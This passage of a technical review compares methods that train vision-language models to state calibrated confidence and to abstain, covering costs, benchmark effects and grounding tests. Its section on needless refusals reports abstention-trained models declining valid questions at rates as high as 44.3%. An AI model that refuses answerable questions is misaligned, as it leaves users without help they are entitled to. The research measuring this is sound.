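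Scaling log-odds never moves a confidence across 0.5, so it can't fully correct a model that states 0.9 for answers that are right 30% of the time. Also adding a constant to the log-odds would solve this.

The ranking can also change if the confidence comes from the probabilities of more than two options. Suppose one answer has a probability of 0.55 and its only rival has 0.45, while another answer has 0.50 and its ten rivals have 0.05 each. At a temperature of T = 0.5, the two answers' probabilities become 0.60 and 0.91, which reverses their order (our calculation).

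Temperature scaling is a stronger alternative to calibration training when a model's token probabilities already rank its answers well. They did for the accuracy-trained model in the RLCR experiments on HotpotQA, where a suitable temperature might have removed much of the calibration error with almost no extra computation.

### Models that can't be trained

Decoding fixes and temperature scaling are the only options for someone who can't change a model's weights, for example because a company offers the model only as an online service. But most decoding fixes need more access than such a service provides.

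| Fix | Needed from the model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| VCD | Logits for each next word | None |
| OPERA | Attention weights and control of beam search | None |
| HALC | Logits for each next word | Object detector and image–text matching model |
| Vision-Language Introspection | Attention weights, and internal states that the user can alter | Image-editing model |
| Woodpecker | Finished text | Models that check claims and rewrite text |
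| Temperature scaling | Any confidence between 0 and 1 | Questions with known answers |

Only Woodpecker and temperature scaling work with a service that returns nothing but text. VCD could also work for yes/no questions if the service returns the probabilities of the most likely words.

Anyone who can train a model could combine the two approaches, but none of these papers applies VCD, OPERA, HALC or Woodpecker to a model after calibration training. SAVOR comes closest, because its second look is a decoding fix. A useful test would be to add HALC or Woodpecker to the accuracy-only model and compare the result with SAVOR.

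Adding a decoding fix to a calibrated model could also make its confidence less accurate, because the model learned how often its ordinary answers are right and the fix may change that rate. Fitting a new temperature with the fix on could correct the overall level of confidence, but only remeasuring AUROC would show whether the model still tends to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

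## What does calibration training cost in general ability and computing?

Calibration training changes the model's weights, so users can't switch it off as they can a decoding fix. A reward meant to stop a model from reporting surfboards that aren't in the image might also make it worse at reading receipts or writing code. The training also takes hundreds of GPU-hours.

### General test scores barely moved

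Ding and colleagues tested four models on MME, MMBench, MMStar and SEED-Bench, which measure general visual ability, before and after SAVOR training. InternVL3-8B's MME total fell from 1,554.2 to 1,552.8. The table shows results for the other three models.

| Model | MME | MMBench | MMStar | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1,580.5 → 1,581.1 | 80.2 → 80.0 | 61.5 → 61.8 | 75.1 → 74.8 |
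| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 1,520.4 → 1,519.2 | 76.3 → 76.6 | 55.8 → 55.7 | 71.2 → 71.4 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.0 | 1,565.8 → 1,564.7 | 79.1 → 78.9 | 59.4 → 59.6 | 74.5 → 74.6 |

Preference tuning lowered MME scores slightly more. InternVL3-8B's total fell to 1,545.3 with POVID, 1,538.2 with HA-DPO and 1,535.6 with RLHF-V. On Qwen3-VL-8B, RLHF-V lowered the total by 17.7 points. These losses are also small, at no more than 1.2% of the total. In an MME subtask with 30 images, one extra wrong answer can lower the score by 5 points, so RLHF-V's loss of 18.6 points on InternVL3-8B could come from as few as four extra wrong answers (our calculation).

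The calibration reward doesn't seem to explain why SAVOR did better than preference tuning here. Accuracy-only GRPO scored 1,550.4, and SAVOR without its calibration reward scored 1,554.1.

It is also unclear what the MME totals cover. Ding and colleagues label them as perception plus cognition, which would make the maximum 2,800. InternVL3-8B's developers reported 2,415 for both parts. At most 800 of those points can come from cognition, so at least 1,615 came from perception. A total of 1,554 is therefore a little low for perception alone and far too low for both parts. If the published totals cover only perception, they don't measure performance on MME's arithmetic and translation questions.

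The scores may also leave out the effect of the second look. Removing it lowered F1 on POPE by 1.9 points but left the MME score unchanged at 1,552.8, which suggests the researchers calculated MME from the first answers. The full system's general ability could therefore be higher or lower than the table shows.

### What the KL penalty can protect

Ding and colleagues attribute the stable scores to a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point during reinforcement learning. A frozen copy of the model from the end of the supervised stage serves as the reference. The training objective subtracts 0.04 times the KL divergence between the two models' output probabilities, so a change in behaviour improves the objective only if it increases the reward by more than the penalty.

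If one reply's advantage is always 0.1 higher than another's, the penalty balances the reward once the odds of the better reply have risen about 12-fold. If the gap is 1, the odds can rise about 70-billion-fold (our derivation, from e^(gap/0.04)). The penalty therefore limits drift that earns little reward but hardly restrains changes that earn much more.

The penalty applies only to the training prompts, which were mostly questions about photographs, so it doesn't directly prevent drift on contracts or computer code. It also can't restore anything lost in the supervised stage, because the reference model has already been through that stage. In the same experiment, ordinary supervised fine-tuning lowered InternVL3-8B's MME total by 5.7 points.

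Like the KL penalty, DPO's β keeps the model near a reference, yet preference tuning lost more on MME. SAVOR also froze the vision encoder and trained only a small set of added weights in the language model, which may have limited its loss of general ability. The ablation has no run without the KL penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

### How an unchanged average can hide losses

MMStar has 1,500 questions, so Qwen3-VL-8B's gain of 0.3 points is a net gain of four or five correct answers. The model might have corrected five answers and made no new errors, or corrected 55 and made 50 new errors, which would matter to anyone who relied on those 50 answers.

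InternVL3-8B's MME total may combine gains on some subtasks with losses on others. MME includes questions about whether an object is present, much like POPE's. If SAVOR raised accuracy on those questions from 85% to 92%, about the size of its gain on POPE, the score for that subtask should rise by about 19 points (our calculation, treating the two answers for each image as independent). The model's total fell by 1.4 points instead. The untrained model may already have answered nearly all of MME's existence questions correctly, or losses on other subtasks may have cancelled the gain.

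In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, Jinyuan Zhang counted gains and losses separately. Every question in the experiment was multiple choice and offered "none of the above", which was correct when the right answer was missing, the options didn't fit the question, or the image was the wrong one. These questions counted as unanswerable. The answerable questions had a right answer among the other options.

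Zhang first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B to answer such questions, then added abstention to the same saved model in several ways. CLIP-UP EmbLoRA trains the model on abstention examples and gives it a signal from CLIP about how well the image and text match. Plain abstention training uses the same examples without that signal. ReFrain, Zhang's own method, keeps the model frozen. The counts of lost and repaired answers are out of 5,626 answerable test items, many of which repeat another item's question with the options reordered.

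| Method | Accuracy, answerable | Right answers lost | Wrong answers repaired | Correct abstention, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting model | 87.22% | – | – | 54.63% |
| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA | 86.85% | 62 | 41 | 64.65% |
| Plain abstention training | 85.32% | 140 | 33 | 87.47% |
| ReFrain, zero-loss budget | 87.22% | 0 | 0 | 61.94% |
| ReFrain, 0.5% budget | 87.08% | 8 | 0 | 74.05% |

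CLIP-UP EmbLoRA changed accuracy by only 0.37 points, but 103 answers switched between right and wrong.

Recently learned answers were the easiest to lose. Plain abstention training spoiled 34 of the 57 answers that the first round of fine-tuning had corrected (60%), but only about 2% of the other right answers (our calculation). Some of this difference is expected, because an answer that one round of training can correct is probably a close call that another can reverse. The 60% is also imprecise, because the 57 answers come from only 28 groups of related images.

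### A veto with a loss budget

ReFrain decides when to override the frozen model's answer in three steps:

1. A linear probe estimates whether the question is answerable. It takes a weighted sum of the scores that the model gives to every possible first token of its answer, so it needs no extra pass through the model.
2. On a separate set of labelled questions, the method finds the highest threshold that keeps the loss of right answers within a chosen budget. The 0.5% budget allowed 12 losses among 2,406 answerable items.
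3. If a new question scores below the threshold, the system replaces the model's answer with "none of the above". Otherwise it leaves the answer alone.

The system can reject an answer but not correct it, so it can't raise accuracy on answerable questions. A developer can, however, change the budget without retraining.

The threshold mattered a great deal. At its default threshold, the same probe abstained correctly on 92.16% of unanswerable questions but lost 298 right answers. *Dr. No* reports a similar problem with other methods that leave the model frozen and use an uncertainty score to decide when to abstain. These methods gained mainly by refusing more often, which lowered their accuracy on answerable questions.

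Plain abstention training remains competitive for a developer who wants as much abstention as possible. With a 1% budget, ReFrain abstained correctly on 82.90% of unanswerable questions and lost 70 right answers. Plain training abstained correctly on 87.47%, lost 140 right answers and corrected 33 wrong ones. Interpolating linearly between ReFrain's results at the 1% budget and at its default threshold, we estimate that it would lose about 180 right answers at plain training's abstention rate.

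Zhang then tested the same models, with their thresholds unchanged, on 912 answerable and 816 unanswerable items based on new science diagrams. ReFrain lost no right answers with either budget. It raised correct abstention from 21.69% to 41.79% with the zero-loss budget and to 66.05% with the 0.5% budget. Plain training reached 70.96%, and this time it lost only four right answers and corrected five wrong ones. CLIP-UP EmbLoRA reached 33.33%, losing seven right answers and correcting 13 wrong ones. The number of right answers lost by training a model to abstain therefore depended heavily on the questions.

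The comparison covers one small fine-tuned model with one training run per method, and no model was trained with a calibration reward. ReFrain would also be harder to apply to captions, which have no "none of the above" option to substitute. But the counting method would work for SAVOR, and Ding and colleagues could publish how many MMStar answers went from right to wrong.

### Needless refusals

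Abstention training can make a model decline questions that it could have answered. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. They used supervised examples, without a calibration reward, to train models to decline when the image was blank or unrelated to the question. Their test covered ten kinds of image, including chest X-rays, documents and street signs.

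On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, needless refusals of questions with a valid image rose from 2.6% to 14.8% on average, but four training runs that differed only in their random seed gave rates from 3.5% to 25.0%. InternVL3-8B varied even more, with one run refusing 6.2% of such questions and another refusing 44.3%. Accuracy in the run with more refusals fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. SAVOR's published scores are averages over three seeds, reported without the spread, so they could conceal a bad run.

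A general test could easily miss this damage. Accuracy on MMStar was 56.3% before the training and 56.7% after it. Improvements from other parts of the training can also hide the damage. On a development set, the untrained Qwen model scored 49.0%, and fine-tuning on valid images alone raised this to 56.2%. Adding the examples of when to decline lowered it to 51.8%, with 22.2% needless refusals. A developer who compared only the first and last scores would see a 2.8-point gain and miss the 4.4-point loss from adding those examples.

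Ahmed and colleagues partly reversed the effect after training by making the first token of a refusal less likely. In one run, this cut needless refusals from 29.2% to 10.0%, while unsupported answers to blank or wrong images rose from 6.0% to 10.3%.

Reinforcement learning may do less harm. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used it to teach a text-only model with three billion parameters to abstain and then explain what was missing. The model's accuracy on answerable questions improved, and its false refusals increased only modestly. How often SAVOR needlessly declines to answer is unknown.

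### Captions, documents and text-only tasks

The general tests in the SAVOR experiment use short answers, so they can't show whether the model's descriptions have become shorter or vaguer. SAVOR's reward slightly favors shorter output. The length penalty is 0.05 × length/512, which is about 0.024 for a 250-token caption and 0.012 for a 125-token one. This difference is tiny compared with the one-point reward for a correct answer. But if all eight rollouts earn the same reward on everything else, GRPO magnifies the difference when it divides by the standard deviation, and length alone determines which captions training reinforces (our derivation).

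Other methods that reduce hallucination do shorten captions or make them less complete:

- **Preference tuning.** *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) found that simply stopping the original model's captions early reproduced most of the CHAIR improvement of three preference-tuned models. It recommends comparing hallucination rates when both models mention the same share of the objects present.
- **A method aimed at attention heads.** In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026), average caption length fell from 61.1 to 29.6 words, and the share of real objects mentioned fell from 78% to 70%.
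- **Decoding fixes.** *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) tested six methods on three models. None achieved both the lowest hallucination and the highest coverage, and most of those that scored well on hallucination mentioned fewer real objects.

None of these is a test of calibration training. SAVOR's Cover score on AMBER and its average caption length would together show whether it has the same problem.

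The general tests used for SAVOR also include no dedicated test of long documents, comparisons between several images, or tasks without images. Documents are a particular concern because the second look sends the model a small crop, which could cut a table off from its headings. Text-only skill is at risk because the added weights are in the language model, which handles every prompt. An operator who stores those weights separately could switch them off for prompts without images and recover the original model exactly, but would lose the trained confidence on those prompts.

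Evidence from the related methods is also narrow. Average accuracy rose with VL-Calibration and with the full version of RAC, but VL-Calibration's tests were mostly mathematics and science problems, and RAC's were all multiple-choice questions.

### The cost of training

The researchers used different GPUs, datasets and output lengths, so these figures give only a rough idea of scale.

| Method | Model size | GPU-hours per training run | GPU |
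|---|---|---|---|
| SAVOR | 8 billion | 288 (36 hours on eight) | H800 |
| VL-Calibration | 4 billion | 240 | H200 |
| VL-Calibration | 8 billion | 450 | H200 |
| VL-Calibration | 30 billion | 1,900 | H200 |
| RAC | 3 to 8 billion | 72 (9 hours on eight) | Blackwell series |

Most of this cost comes from reinforcement learning itself, which accuracy-only training also needs. A squared penalty on stated confidence adds only a little arithmetic to each rollout. The other parts of these methods add more:

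- SAVOR needs a supervised first stage, and labelling its examples takes about 250,000 sampled responses (our calculation).
- VL-Calibration runs each image description through the model again with most of the image hidden. Xiao and colleagues found that this added 15 seconds to a 140-second training step for the 8-billion-parameter model.
- RAC samples eight rollouts with the clean image and eight with the damaged one, so each question needs twice as many as in ordinary GRPO with groups of eight.

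The masked-image pass is cheap compared with buying labels. Xiao and colleagues estimate that having Gemini 3 Pro judge the descriptions, at $0.03 each, would cost $43,200 for one training cycle. By our calculation, the whole run for the 8-billion-parameter model would cost about a tenth of that, even at $10 per GPU-hour.

Developing a method also takes more computing than a single run. Cui and colleagues used about 2,880 GPU-hours for about 40 runs, including exploratory runs and ablations. More rollouts may not be worth the extra computing. Raising SAVOR's group size from eight to 16 roughly doubles the text the model must generate, but it lowered ECE only from 0.085 to 0.082.

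### The cost of each answer

A trained model also has to write its confidence in every response. For a yes/no question, the labels and the number may use more tokens than the answer. SAVOR's format pairs each checkable phrase with a number, which we estimate could add around 100 tokens to a caption with a dozen such phrases. Ding and colleagues don't report the number of extra tokens, and the 16.5% increase in latency they report covers only the second look.

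SAVOR and VL-Calibration both put the confidence score after the answer, so a program that doesn't need the score can avoid some of this computation by stopping the model once the answer is complete. With SAVOR, stopping there also skips the second look, which depends on the confidence score. VL-Calibration's image description and reasoning come before the answer, so the user has to wait for them either way.

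## Does the trained confidence track what the model saw?

A VL-Calibration model describes the image, reasons, answers and then states its confidence. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, found that the stated confidence hardly depends on the earlier steps, and that calibration training often weakened the connection. If confidence doesn't depend on the description, it can't show which part of the description is false.

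### Three tests of the written reasoning

The main tests compare Qwen3-VL-4B before and after VL-Calibration. In one test, the researchers replaced the model's description, reasoning or answer with another version and measured how much the probabilities of the possible confidence scores changed. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1, and treated anything up to 0.1 as almost no change. The table shows how often the change was that small on four mathematical benchmarks.

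| Part replaced | Almost no change, untrained | Almost no change, VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

Another test hid part of the written reasoning. The text stayed in place, but the model could not attend to the hidden words when it produced its confidence. Average confidence fell slightly as the hidden share increased from 0% to 75%, then rose when all the reasoning was hidden.

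The last test concerned phrases of doubt such as "wait" and "let me recheck", which appeared in 22.5% of the untrained model's outputs and 57.2% of VL-Calibration's. The researchers cut the reasoning off twice, once just before such a phrase and once after the sentence containing it, kept the final answer the same, and compared the two confidences. The confidences differed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the untrained model and 49.0% for VL-Calibration. Neither model's confidence fell systematically after it expressed doubt.

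### TGS-self and TGS-pair

Yang and colleagues turn these tests into two trajectory-grounding scores, where "trajectory" is their word for the description, reasoning and answer together. Both scores use the expected confidence μ, which is the average of the confidence values from 0 to 1, weighted by the probability the model gives each.

TGS-self = average of [μ(reasoning visible) − μ(reasoning hidden)]

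TGS-pair = average of [μ(good version) − μ(bad version)]

TGS-self uses the model's own reasoning and leaves the answer visible in both conditions. TGS-pair compares good and bad versions of text from other models. A large model with access to the right answer wrote the good versions, and each bad version contains one planted error in the description, the reasoning or the answer. The researchers calculate a score for each of these three parts and average the scores. A positive score means that the reasoning raises confidence (TGS-self) or that better text gets higher confidence (TGS-pair).

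The table gives averages over ten benchmarks, six of them mathematical.

| Model | ECE | AUROC | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 0.432 | 0.537 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| VL-Calibration | 0.116 | 0.764 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 0.402 | 0.561 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| VL-Calibration | 0.081 | 0.768 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

Calibration improved greatly while both grounding scores fell. Planted errors in the description had the least effect on confidence. TGS-self is negative, but clearly so only for the 8B model, because the 4B model's 95% interval (−0.037 to 0.013) includes zero.

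The ECE and AUROC figures come from the VL-Calibration paper, whose untrained baselines are not always consistent. Yang and colleagues reported an ECE of 0.402 for the untrained 8B model, but 0.275 when they compared it with InternVL3.5-8B, so the true improvement may be smaller than the 0.402 baseline suggests.

### Which results survive the objections?

The replacement test is weaker than it looks because the researchers asked for new descriptions and reasoning that stayed true to the image and kept the same answer. Replacing one accurate description with another shouldn't change confidence in the answer. The comparison between models is also uneven, because VL-Calibration outputs two confidence scores and the researchers averaged the change over both. If a new description changed only the visual confidence, with a divergence of 0.18, the average would be 0.09, which counts as almost no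 change (our calculation).

When all the reasoning is hidden, the answer follows a blank, which never happened in training. The model's confidence may then be little more than a default, so the rise at 100% is hard to interpret.

A deeper problem with TGS-self is that it can be zero even when the reasoning helps separate right answers from wrong ones. A perfectly calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy. The answers are the same with and without the reasoning, so if the model were perfectly calibrated in both cases, the two averages would be equal and TGS-self would be exactly zero (our derivation). Suppose a model gets seven of ten questions right. With its reasoning hidden, its confidence is 0.7 on every question. With the reasoning visible, its confidence is 0.85 on the seven right answers and 0.35 on the three wrong ones. The average is still 0.7, so TGS-self is zero,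 although the reasoning has raised AUROC from 0.5 to 1. Comparing AUROC with and without the reasoning would be a better test.

Phrases of doubt are ambiguous too. "Let me recheck" may introduce a check that succeeds, in which case confidence should stay the same or rise.

TGS-pair is a better test because it hides nothing and its bad versions contain real errors. A false detail in the description needn't lower confidence in an answer that is still right, so the clearest evidence comes from changing a right answer to a wrong one. VL-Calibration's 8B model averaged 0.065 over the three parts. If neither of the other two scores was negative, changing the answer lowered confidence by at most about 0.2 on average (our calculation). Some of the errors were hard to spot, and a separate model picked out the wrong answer in 72.8% of a sample of pairs (guessing would give 50%). But confidence that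 followed the written answer should still have fallen further.

The description results also count against VL-Calibration specifically, because the researchers scored them with its separate visual confidence, which is meant to judge the description. On a set of GQA questions about everyday photographs, the 8B model's TGS-pair fell from 0.145 before training to 0.011 after.

The confidence may still depend on the image, because the model can attend to the image directly when it writes the number, bypassing its own description. VL-Calibration's average confidence fell sharply when Xiao and colleagues removed the images. Confidence obtained this way could be a good measure of how hard a picture is for the model. It would be less useful for a caption, because "red umbrella" and "blue umbrella" would get the same confidence if the picture were equally clear.

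Yang and colleagues did not examine SAVOR, and Ding and colleagues didn't test whether its confidence follows the image.

### Swapping the image

A more decisive test is to keep the question and replace the image with another real one that has a different right answer. Unlike a blank or noisy image, a real substitute gives the model no sign that something is missing. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test for questions about medical images. It uses only the cases where the model is right about the original image and wrong about the substitute. Each case scores 1 if the model's confidence fell, 0.5 if it stayed the same and 0 if it rose, so an average of 0.5 means confidence did not respond overall to the change of image. A stricter version keeps only the cases where the model gave the same answer for both images.

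They trained two small models on SLAKE, a set of medical images with questions, and tested them on held-out SLAKE images.

| Model and training | AUROC | Image-swap score | Strict version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, accuracy-only | 0.535 | 0.516 | 0.507 |
| RLCR | 0.822 | 0.533 | 0.514 |
| VL-Calibration | 0.756 | 0.553 | 0.500 |
| MedGemma1.5-4B, accuracy-only | 0.506 | 0.503 | 0.504 |
| RLCR | 0.771 | 0.527 | 0.507 |
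| VL-Calibration | 0.851 | 0.608 | 0.580 |

After calibration training, confidence was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it barely responded to the swap. The score is one half plus half the difference between the share of cases where confidence fell and the share where it rose. With RLCR on Qwen, that difference was only about 7 percentage points. The largest difference was about 22 points, for VL-Calibration on MedGemma (our derivation).

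One reason is that the RLCR models used few distinct confidence values. In the run that Xie and colleagues checked, the models stated only 0 or 100, so most swaps probably produced a tie. This may be because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can push confidence toward extremes. Xie and colleagues kept this step, which the original RLCR experiments left out, but they didn't test training without it. Other differences, such as their use of small models, could also explain the result.

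The RLCR models may have based their confidence largely on the type of question. On SLAKE, Qwen's AUROC was 0.885 for open questions but only 0.516 for closed ones, such as yes/no questions. On VQA-RAD, a radiology set it hadn't trained on, its overall AUROC was 0.709. The model got 63% of the closed questions right and 14% of the open ones, so a confidence score based only on question type would have reached an AUROC of about 0.74 (our calculation).

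The model had information about the image but was weak at turning it into a stated confidence. Xie and colleagues' own method, DualRead, trains small classifiers on the internal activations of the accuracy-only model. On SLAKE, it had an AUROC of about 0.95 for both models and image-swap scores of 0.784 and 0.819.

The same test would be easy to run on SAVOR with POPE, which asks about the same kinds of object in many photographs. POPE has 3,000 questions about at most 80 kinds of object, so each kind comes up at least 37 times on average (our calculation). A tester could pair a photograph where the model correctly reports a surfboard with one where it reports a surfboard that isn't there, and check whether its confidence is lower for the second.

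### Accuracy on familiar questions, consistency elsewhere

If confidence doesn't closely follow the image, it must depend on something else. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what that might be in ten text-only models. They trained each model to predict, before it answered a multiple-choice question, the probability it would give to the right option. They read this prediction from the model's internal activations, not its text.

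The training worked by the usual standard. The correlation between confidence and accuracy on held-out topics rose from 0.04, for confidence the untrained models stated in words, to 0.73. The researchers then compared the trained confidence with the consistency of the model's answers:

consistency = 1 − H / log(M)

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the M options. Consistency is 1 when the model always picks the same option and 0 when it picks at random.

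On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, confidence followed accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions from held-out specialties, confidence correlated more with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence also followed consistency on science or medical questions. Across about 38,600 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy.

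Consistency is a reasonable substitute for accuracy when a model is usually right, because the answers it gives consistently are mostly correct. Using it also requires no knowledge of the topic, which is probably why it transfers. Yax and colleagues found that models learned to match their confidence to their consistency early in training, and learned how accurate they were on particular kinds of question later.

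The study used no images or written reasoning, and none of the models stated its trained confidence in words. It is not known whether SAVOR or VL-Calibration works the same way. If they do, their confidence will be least reliable when the model firmly believes something false, and a strong language prior produces such beliefs.

### Hallucinations that the model repeats every time

Suppose the umbrella in a photograph is blue and a model chooses among four colours. We calculated the values in the table by applying the consistency formula to three sets of probabilities.

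| Blue (right) | Red | Green | White | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 97% | 1% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 | 0 |

Confidence based on consistency would be low for the guess in the last row but similarly high for the first two rows, even though one answer is nearly always right and the other nearly always wrong. Yax and colleagues saw this problem, with trained confidence far too high on many questions that the models reliably got wrong.

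Errors like this are common enough to matter. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two text-only models 100 trivia questions and sampled three more answers to each. All three matched the original answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. These counts are small, but the OSCAR experiments gave similar evidence for images, where LLaVA confirmed most of the objects it had hallucinated.

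This limits what a model can learn from SAVOR's first stage, because the labels come partly from agreement among five sampled responses. If a model mentions a nonexistent surfboard in 95% of its captions, all five will mention it 77% of the time, and the average label from sampling will be 0.95 (our calculation). Sampling 100 captions instead of five would make the label vary less, but it would still be close to 0.95. Only outside evidence, such as an annotation of the objects in the photograph, can bring the label closer to the truth.

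SAVOR's second stage compares confidence with such annotations. If all eight rollouts include the nonexistent surfboard but one states a lower confidence, that rollout gets a higher reward, so training can correct the stated confidence. In Yax and colleagues' models, however, that kind of learning did not generalize far beyond the training questions.

Consistency checks still catch many hallucinations. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) used a vision-language model's own consistency as a training signal and reduced its hallucination rate on AMBER from 36.4% to 10.3%. Such a signal can't detect errors that the model makes every time.

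### New kinds of image

Calibration learned on one set of images carries over only partly to others. After training their models on SLAKE, Xie and colleagues tested them on six other sets of medical questions, including questions about pathology slides and chest X-rays.

| Model and training | AUROC, SLAKE | AUROC, new sets | ECE, SLAKE | ECE, new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, untrained | 0.579 | 0.696 | 0.539 | 0.438 |
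| RLCR | 0.822 | 0.613 | 0.150 | 0.363 |
| VL-Calibration | 0.756 | 0.633 | 0.183 | 0.306 |
| MedGemma1.5-4B, untrained | 0.615 | 0.590 | 0.430 | 0.371 |
| RLCR | 0.771 | 0.601 | 0.172 | 0.374 |
| VL-Calibration | 0.851 | 0.661 | 0.085 | 0.264 |

On the new sets, VL-Calibration still had a lower ECE than the untrained models but lost most of its AUROC gain. On Qwen, both methods ranked answers worse than the untrained model did. That comparison slightly favours the untrained model, because the researchers read its confidence from token probabilities, which allow finer distinctions than a written number. Classifiers on internal activations also lost AUROC. DualRead's fell from about 0.95 to 0.67 on Qwen and 0.65 on MedGemma.

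Training on mathematics and science problems doesn't reliably help with photographs either. On the GQA questions that Yang and colleagues used, VL-Calibration's AUROC was about 0.01 lower than the untrained model's at both sizes. ECE improved for the 8B model, from 0.338 to 0.246, but worsened for the 4B model, from 0.200 to 0.223. AUROC did improve in Xiao and colleagues' own tests on A-OKVQA, another set of questions about photographs, rising from 0.584 to 0.695 for the 4B model and from 0.642 to 0.691 for the 8B model.

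The most encouraging result comes from a smaller change in data between training and testing. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2026) trains MedGemma to state confidence in the chest X-ray reports it writes. The method, ConRad, uses a logarithmic score and updates only the confidence tokens, so the model can't earn reward by writing deliberately bad reports. After training on one collection of X-rays, the model had an ECE of 0.034 on another, compared with 0.310 for the untrained model. But both collections show the same part of the body, and a model that always stated its average score would also have a low ECE. The paper gives no measure of ranking on the new collection.

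ConRad also includes a rare test of trained confidence in single claims, which SAVOR's evaluation lacks. When the model gave a confidence for every sentence, ECE fell from 0.438 to 0.239 and AUROC rose from 0.558 to 0.633 on the familiar collection. The reference reports supported 42% of all the model's sentences, 56% of those with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, and 64% of the 53 with full confidence. A radiologist could use these scores to decide which sentences to check first, but would still need to check the rest.

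A separate detector may transfer better if its training contrasts real images with blacked-out ones. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, trained a small classifier on a frozen model's activations and penalized it for giving a blacked-out image nearly as much confidence as the real one. They trained it only on GQA photographs, then tested it on five models with photographs, medical images, financial charts and college-level problems. Its average ECE was 0.071 and its AUROC 0.786. However, about 70% of the test questions came from GQA and POPE, so the average mostly reflects ordinary photographs. When Xie and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on SLAKE and tested it on the six new medical sets, its AUROC was only about 0.64.

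No study seems to have measured whether a vision-language model trained with a calibration reward on photographs or mathematics stays calibrated on scanned contracts, receipts and forms.
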